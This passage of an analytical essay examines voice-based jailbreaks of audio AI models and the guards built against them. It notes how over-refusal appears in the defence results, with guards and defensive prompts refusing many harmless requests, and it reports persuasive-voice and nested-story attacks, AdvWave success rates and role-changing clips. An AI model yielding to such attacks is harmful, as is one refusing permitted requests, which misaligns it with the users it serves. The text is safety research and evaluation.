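In the separate table, the figures labelled "authoritative" come from each model's best style, which was never the authoritative one. This raises the gain for GPT-4o Realtime from 5.6 points to 9.3. For Gemini, the mismatch in the neutral figures reduces the gain from 3.7 points to 0.7.

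The disagreement matters most for Qwen. In the detailed results, the authoritative style's rate was 23 points higher than the neutral voice's. That same rate is almost one point lower than the neutral figure in the separate table. Yu and colleagues do not explain the difference. They say delivery added 10 to 20% across models in this test, but the separate table shows gains of 9.3, 0.7 and 4.3 points.

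The main table also conflicts with the detailed results, giving 86% instead of 92% as the best result for Gemini on MaliciousInstruct. This error makes the attack look weaker, so the mistakes do not all favour the study's conclusion.

### Broken answers on Qwen

Even without the conflicting figures, Qwen would be a poor test of whether a voice weakens refusals. The attack failed on only six of the 520 requests when the stories were typed, so a voice could have reduced refusals very little.

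Speech caused many more failures, but Yu and colleagues found that only 13.1% of failed spoken attempts were refusals. In 43.0% the model stopped too early, in 34.9% it repeated a sentence or two indefinitely, and in 9.1% it did both. They suggest that Qwen, the smallest of the three models, has trouble producing a stable answer from audio.

Persuasion is unlikely to explain most of Qwen's gain. In the detailed results, neutral recordings failed 43.85% of the time. If 13.1% of those failures were refusals, refusals made up about 6% of all attempts. Overcoming every refusal would therefore add only about 6 points, but the five styles gained between 20 and 28. The rest would have to come from fewer broken answers. This is an estimate, because the published breakdown does not separate the styles.

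Four of Qwen's five styled rates on AdvBench do not match any whole number of requests out of 520, so some attempts may be missing from the counts.

### Where 98.26% comes from

The 98.26% success rate comes from adding the persuasive styles to AdvWave, not from the nested stories. AdvWave is the automated attack that rewrites a request for up to 30 rounds. With an ordinary synthetic voice, it had already succeeded on 466 of the AdvBench requests (89.61%) on Gemini. The styles raised that to 511.

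The abstract attributes the figure to the narrative format and compares it with text-only attacks. On the same model and requests, the nested stories reached 88.65% when spoken in the most effective style, only 2.5 points more than when typed.

Persuasive styles raised AdvWave's success rate by 4 to 18 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and collection. In the ninth, Qwen on JailbreakBench, the rate fell from 80% to 73%. These results look more consistent than those for the stories, but they are harder to interpret because AdvWave's next wording depends partly on the scores of earlier rounds, so a change of voice can also change the words.

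The styled search also kept the highest-scoring style from each round for the next one. Finding that style presumably took several recordings per round, which would give the attack more chances to succeed. Yu and colleagues say both versions had the same attack budget, but they do not explain how they counted the extra recordings.

### Human readers and another speech program

Two small checks changed the source of the voice. In one, people recorded the stories for 20 AdvBench requests, and in the other, Gemini's text-to-speech software read the stories for 50.

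| Voice and model | Typed | Plain voice | Authoritative voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, GPT-4o | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Human, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini software, GPT-4o | 23 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Gemini software, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 39 of 50 |

When people read the stories aloud, GPT-4o's result for each of the two voices differs by one request from its result for typed stories. Yu and colleagues take the check as evidence that the effect is not limited to synthetic speech, but 20 requests are too few to establish that. The strongest result is GPT-4o's gain of five requests with Gemini's software. Even if no other requests changed, all five would move in that direction by chance about once in 32 comparisons. Still, the authoritative voice did better than the plain one in all four rows, and the difference on GPT-4o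 is in the same direction as in the main test.

The typed results in the human check are also surprisingly low. Gemini gave harmful answers to 86% of typed stories in the full test but to 12 of 20 in the human check. A random sample of 20 from the 520 would have a rate that low less than once in 200 draws. A small sample makes a rate less certain but doesn't push it down, although the researchers attribute the lower rates to the sample size. Something else about the test may have changed, such as the model version.

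### With and without the story

Yu and colleagues also removed the story and had the plain JailbreakBench requests read in neutral and urgent voices. Success rose from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. They describe this as an increase of up to 30%, a relative figure, and conclude that delivery alone can work as an attack. On 300 requests, that is two more successes on GPT-4o Realtime and four more on Gemini.

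In an appendix, the researchers reach the opposite conclusion, that tone alone is not enough to overcome the models' safeguards. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 5% of plain requests when they were typed and 6% when they were spoken, whether the voice was neutral or authoritative. This agrees with Qian and Li's results for GPT-4o.

Together, the JailbreakBench results show how the story and the voice combined. The counts are successes out of 300. For stories, the last column averages the five styles.

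| Model and wording | Neutral voice | Persuasive voice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime, plain request | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o Realtime, story | 142 | 180 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plain request | 13 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, story | 264 | 258 |

The story accounted for most of the added successes. Told in a neutral voice, it added 139 on GPT-4o Realtime and 251 on Gemini. Persuasive delivery then added 38 on GPT-4o Realtime and none on Gemini.

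On GPT-4o Realtime, persuasive delivery raised the number of successes from 3 to 5 out of 300 with a plain request, and from 142 to 180 out of 300 with a story. In both cases, the odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.7. The larger gain with the story doesn't necessarily mean that the story made the model more responsive to tone, because a model that refuses almost every plain request has few borderline cases for a persuasive voice to tip. The estimate for plain requests rests on only two extra successes, so the true effect there could be much larger, or zero.

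Gemini's high success rate does not fully explain why a persuasive voice failed to help there. If the voice had multiplied the odds of success by 1.7, successes would have risen from 264 to about 277, but they fell slightly.

To test whether a story makes GPT-4o Realtime more sensitive to a voice, a researcher would need plain requests that the model already grants about half the time. For the bakery's assistant, that might be a question about one ingredient of the lemon cake instead of the whole recipe. If a persuasive voice raised the success rate of that question as much as it raised the story's, the voice's effect would not depend on the story.

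## Safeguards and what they cost honest users

A safeguard against persuasive stories can also hinder a novelist who is dictating a burglary and asks the assistant to play an old safecracker teaching his nephew. One that reacts to a panicked voice can fail a person in danger. A frightened mother might say her son has swallowed some of his grandmother's heart tablets and ask how many would be dangerous, but a poisoner could ask the same question in the same words.

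Any safeguard that works from a transcript receives stories and pleas, because they are in the words, but a safeguard has to process the sound to pick up the fear in the mother's voice.

### A guard trained on attacks

Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, describe a guard that checks a recording before the assistant's main model receives it. They built it on Whisper-small, an OpenAI speech recogniser, but the guard does not wait for a transcript. It averages Whisper's internal description of the sound over the whole recording:

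h = (1/T) Σ eₜ

Here T is the number of short time frames in the recording, and eₜ is the description of frame t. A small network then turns h into a probability that the request is malicious.

The guard can therefore respond to tone as well as words, but averaging across frames weakens the influence of anything brief. If a forbidden sentence lasts three seconds in a 25-second story, only about an eighth of the frames come from it, although each frame also carries some information about its surroundings. The guard also trims recordings to 30 seconds, so it would miss most of a dictated chapter.

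Voice actors recorded 6,310 clips in a studio, and the developers set aside 947 for testing. The safe clips were everyday commands, such as setting a timer. The malicious ones were mostly attacks on the assistant itself, such as demands for its hidden instructions or false claims to be an administrator. On the test clips, the guard missed seven of 300 malicious requests and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones.

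Feng and colleagues placed VoiceShield in front of the ten open models they had used to compare stories with other wordings. They separately tested a defensive prompt, a written instruction that tells the model what to refuse. The table gives average attack success rates and then the benign refusal rate.

| Request | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
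| Literal jailbreak | 0.176 | 0.004 | 0.073 |
| Diluted request | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 |
| Narrative | 0.376 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| Best of 20 voices | 0.458 | 0.441 | 0.098 |
| Best of 20 audio edits, such as noise or echo | 0.223 | 0.189 | 0.022 |
| **Harmless requests refused** | **0.171** | **0.307** | **0.461** |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the literal jailbreaks and more than half of the successful stories, but only about a third of the harmful answers to plain requests. Its training probably explains the difference. Many of the malicious clips it was trained on told a model to ignore its rules, as literal jailbreaks do. The stories gave the model a role, and one published example of a malicious clip similarly tells the assistant that it is now in a special mode. VoiceShield may therefore react more to attempts to change how the assistant behaves than to the harm in the request. If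 so, it could flag the novelist's scene of a safecracker teaching his nephew even when the lesson is harmless.

The guard barely helped when attackers could try 20 voices, but this does not show that it ignores emotion, because the voices also spoke ten languages. Ranjan and colleagues trained the guard only on English, and only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. They warn that it will not work reliably in other languages.

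The false alarms were far more common than in the developers' own test. Voxtral-Small refused one of the 100 harmless requests by itself and 14 behind the guard, so the guard must have blocked about 13. This is probably because the harmless requests in the ten-model test can mention drugs, violence or fraud, which makes them harder to recognise as safe than a request for a timer.

Even these figures do not directly cover the novelist or the mother. Feng and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests spoken plainly in a calm male voice, without testing the same requests as stories or in a frightened voice.

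The mother has particular reason to worry about VoiceShield. Ranjan and colleagues describe urgency and stress in a voice as tools of manipulation, and their malicious clips include commands spoken with unusual intonation or over background noise. The one safe clip their guard wrongly flagged had a non-native accent and two people talking at once. A mother shouting over a crying child sounds more like those recordings than like a calm request for a timer. The developers say that nobody should use the guard for urgent intervention.

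### Guards that combine words and sound

SALMONN-Guard is a complete audio-language model, Qwen2.5-Omni, retrained as a guard. It receives the recording and any typed text, so it can use the story, the plea and the tone. When it detects a harmful request, it refuses instead of passing the request on.

Yang and colleagues, who developed the guard, tested it on their staged dialogues between two speakers. The dialogues succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 64% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two kinds of spoken attack that were not in the guard's training succeeded 0% and 3% of the time. For the team's own three attacks combined, the success rate is 11% in the detailed results but 20% in the abstract.

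SALMONN-Guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings, but those recordings had no harmful content, which makes them easier to classify than a burglary scene from a novel.

The training data could make the guard unfair to novelists. More than four-fifths of the examples were harmful, and most of those came from an attack that combines a harmful request with an innocent introduction. In the published example, the speaker claims to need a scene in a chemistry laboratory for a novel. A guard trained on such recordings might learn to treat that explanation as a warning sign unless its 1,828 harmless examples included genuine novelists.

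*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) examines the words and the sound separately. One detector transcribes the speech, including any story or plea, and scores the transcript for 15 kinds of risk, such as fraud and self-harm. The other scores the sound for children's voices, the voices of public figures, and noises such as gunfire or screams of distress.

The developer writes rules that combine the scores. A rule with one sound score s and one content score c applies only if

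s ≥ τₛ and c ≥ τ꜀

where the two values of τ are thresholds chosen by the developer. For example, a rule might block a request if the scores for a child's voice and for sexual content are both at least 0.5. Other rules can allow a request or hold it for review.

These rules strongly affect what happens to the mother. The transcript of her question might score highly for drugs or self-harm, and her voice for distress. A rule that treats distress as an extra danger would block her because she is frightened. A developer could instead use the same two scores to put her through to emergency advice.

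Kang and colleagues tested harmless material that looks suspicious, such as news reports, safety training and entertainment. Their English content tests contain 4,275 such examples and the same number of unsafe ones. The transcript detector was right 93.6% of the time on speech, but overall accuracy does not separate false alarms from missed unsafe examples. If the speech tests were also evenly split, the 6.4% error rate could include false alarms on anywhere from none to 12.8% of the harmless examples.

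The researchers also kept only examples on which three annotators agreed. This makes the labels more consistent, but it probably removes the borderline crime scenes that a novelist would want help with.

Making such a guard more cautious can make it far less accurate. When Kang and colleagues lowered every threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, the full system's accuracy on speech fell from 83% to 22%. They think the system was reacting to too many weak signals.

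### An instruction to the model

A defensive prompt relies on the assistant's own model instead of adding a detector. In an end-to-end system, that model receives both the speaker's words and their tone.

Feng and colleagues' defensive prompt raised the average benign refusal rate from 17% to 46%, although its wording seems fair to novelists. It tells the model to answer harmless requests normally, even on sensitive topics, and mentions fiction and history. The model should refuse only to give usable instructions for causing harm, and should do so briefly and offer a safe alternative. Of 200 plain requests, half of them harmless, all ten models answered 23 with no defence, 14 with VoiceShield and two with the defensive prompt.

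The averages hide large differences between models. The figures below are counts out of 100 requests.

| Model | Harmful stories answered: no defence | Guard | Prompt | Harmless requests refused: no defence | Guard | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 23 | 53 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 12 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 29 | 52 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 37 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 26 | 26 |
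| MiDashengLM-7B | 52 | 23 | 15 | 5 | 22 | 14 |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 56 | 73 | 75 |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 35 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 25 | 59 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 20 | 9 | 0 | 24 | 33 | 62 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 45 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 37 | 40 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 75 | 34 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 29 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 86 | 39 | 18 | 1 | 14 | 51 |

On MiDashengLM, the prompt stopped more harmful stories than the guard and refused fewer harmless requests. On Voxtral-Mini, the guard did better on both measures. Audio Flamingo 3 had answered only five harmful stories without the prompt, so the prompt helped very little, and it made the model refuse 47 more harmless requests.

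The prompt also backfired with some models. Voxtral-Small answered 50 diluted requests with it, up from 39 without it. For MOSS-Audio-4B, the number of requests that succeeded in at least one of 20 voices rose from 12 to 22. A developer would need to test a defensive prompt on the particular model before relying on it.

Honest callers greatly outnumber attackers, so even a small rise in the refusal rate affects many of them. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 callers tell a story to get a forbidden answer, and the other 9,900 make harmless requests like those in the test. On the average figures, VoiceShield would prevent about 21 harmful answers and refuse an extra 1,350 or so honest callers. The prompt would prevent 28 harmful answers and refuse an extra 2,870 or so. Most people ask about less sensitive things, such as a bakery's opening hours, so the real number of extra refusals should be lower,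 though novelists who write about crime might still be refused nearly as often as these figures suggest.

Delay is a smaller problem. VoiceShield added 0.14 seconds per request, and blocked callers get a response sooner than usual because the guard sends a fixed refusal without running the main model.

These results come from open models tested with one defence at a time. GPT-Live combines several defences, so its balance between protection and needless refusals could be quite different.

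### What training has to teach

Safety training alone can make a model refuse too often, as it seems to have done with MOSS-Audio-4B. In their survey of defences, Feng and colleagues describe three ways of training audio models to be safer. One uses synthetic harmful recordings with small distortions added to mislead the model. Another, called SEA, generates artificial versions of the model's internal representations, so developers don't need real recordings of attacks. A third rearranges the model's internal representations to balance safety against needless refusals. Feng and colleagues warn that such training is expensive.

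To deal with emotional speech, training would need pairs of harmful and harmless requests spoken in the same range of voices. If the only panicked voices in the training set belong to people asking for something forbidden, the model may learn to refuse because of the panic itself. The model should refuse the lemon cake recipe and answer the mother's question, whether the caller is sobbing or calm.

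The assistant also should not ignore tone altogether. The mother's fear does not change the facts about the tablets, but it suggests that the assistant should tell her to call emergency services before explaining anything else. Training therefore has to reward the assistant for adjusting the order and manner of its answer in response to fear, but not for giving a frightened caller information that the rules forbid.

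To serve the novelist, the model needs similar pairs of training examples. One request would be for a story about a safecracker's pride in his work and the nephew's nerves, and the matching request would be for a story that includes instructions for opening a particular safe. A model trained only on the harmful requests could learn to avoid stories about safecrackers.

### Checks on the answer

If a check is applied only to the assistant's finished answer, its input includes nothing about the caller's tone and only the parts of the story that the assistant repeats.

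This check could suit the novelist, whose safecracker can grumble about his nephew's clumsy hands without triggering it. It may still wrongly flag convincing technical detail as a working method. If it runs while the assistant is speaking, it may also cut the scene off mid-sentence.

The same mistake could be more serious for the mother. A useful answer may name a drug and an amount, which a filter might also look for in instructions for poisoning someone. If the filter doesn't see her question, it can't tell that the answer is about a child's accident. OpenAI says GPT-Live can steer a reply, play a safety message or end the call. After a false alarm, steering her towards emergency help would be reasonable, but ending the call could be disastrous.

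AudioGuard is designed to check both incoming and outgoing speech. The full system took 1.4 seconds per sample on its developers' hardware, compared with 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3 used as a guard, though the Gemini figure includes the time to reach Google's servers. A 1.4-second wait before the assistant speaks is a noticeable pause in conversation. If the assistant starts speaking before the check finishes, the caller may hear part of a harmful answer.

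### Judging the whole conversation

Checking requests or answers one at a time can miss something that becomes clear over a longer call. *LALM-as-a-Judge*, published in February 2026, tested how well models can judge a whole spoken conversation. It started with 100 safe synthetic dialogues of three to ten turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, using eight categories of harm and five levels of severity. Text-to-speech software then read the new turn in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 dialogues, each with a single unsafe turn.

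The judges gave each dialogue a safety score from 0 to 1. For each level of severity i, the study calculated

Δᵢ = s₀ − sᵢ

where s₀ is the average score for the safe dialogues and sᵢ is the average for dialogues at that level. A judge's sensitivity is the smallest of the five drops, so it reflects the level of harm that the judge notices least.

In the main comparison of four models, the most sensitive judge was Llama 3.1, a text-only model, which had a sensitivity of 0.457 when it read the exact script. Its sensitivity fell to 0.282 when it read transcripts from a large version of Whisper, even though Whisper got only about 2% of the words wrong in the unsafe turns. The study's explanation is that the harm often depends on a few words, so one mistake can hide it. Panicked speech over background noise would probably be harder to transcribe than these clean recordings.

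Adding sound to the script helped only some judges. With sound, Qwen2-Audio ranked severity levels better, but its sensitivity hardly changed, from 0.229 to 0.231. Across the judges, sound helped most with ranking hate and deception, where how a person says something can change its meaning.

The position of the unsafe turn also affected the judges. Llama's sensitivity on the exact script differed by an average of 0.31, about two-thirds of its overall sensitivity, depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. Changing a judge's instructions could move its sensitivity by as much as 0.4, so a provider may end up with a very different safeguard just by rewording them.

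The study's dialogues contain unsafe statements, such as threats and harassment, and the harm is always in a single turn. They do not test whether a judge can recognise a safecracking method spread over several scenes that each look harmless. A judge looking for violence or dangerous behaviour might also flag the novelist's burglary on the first page.

Human raters also made mistakes. Five of them listened to 160 of the dialogues and read the scripts without knowing which were unsafe. On average they caught 97% of the unsafe dialogues but flagged 15% of the safe ones. According to the study, the task may have encouraged them to find harm in innocent remarks. A provider that sends doubtful calls to human reviewers could have the same problem, and the mother may not have time to wait for their decision.
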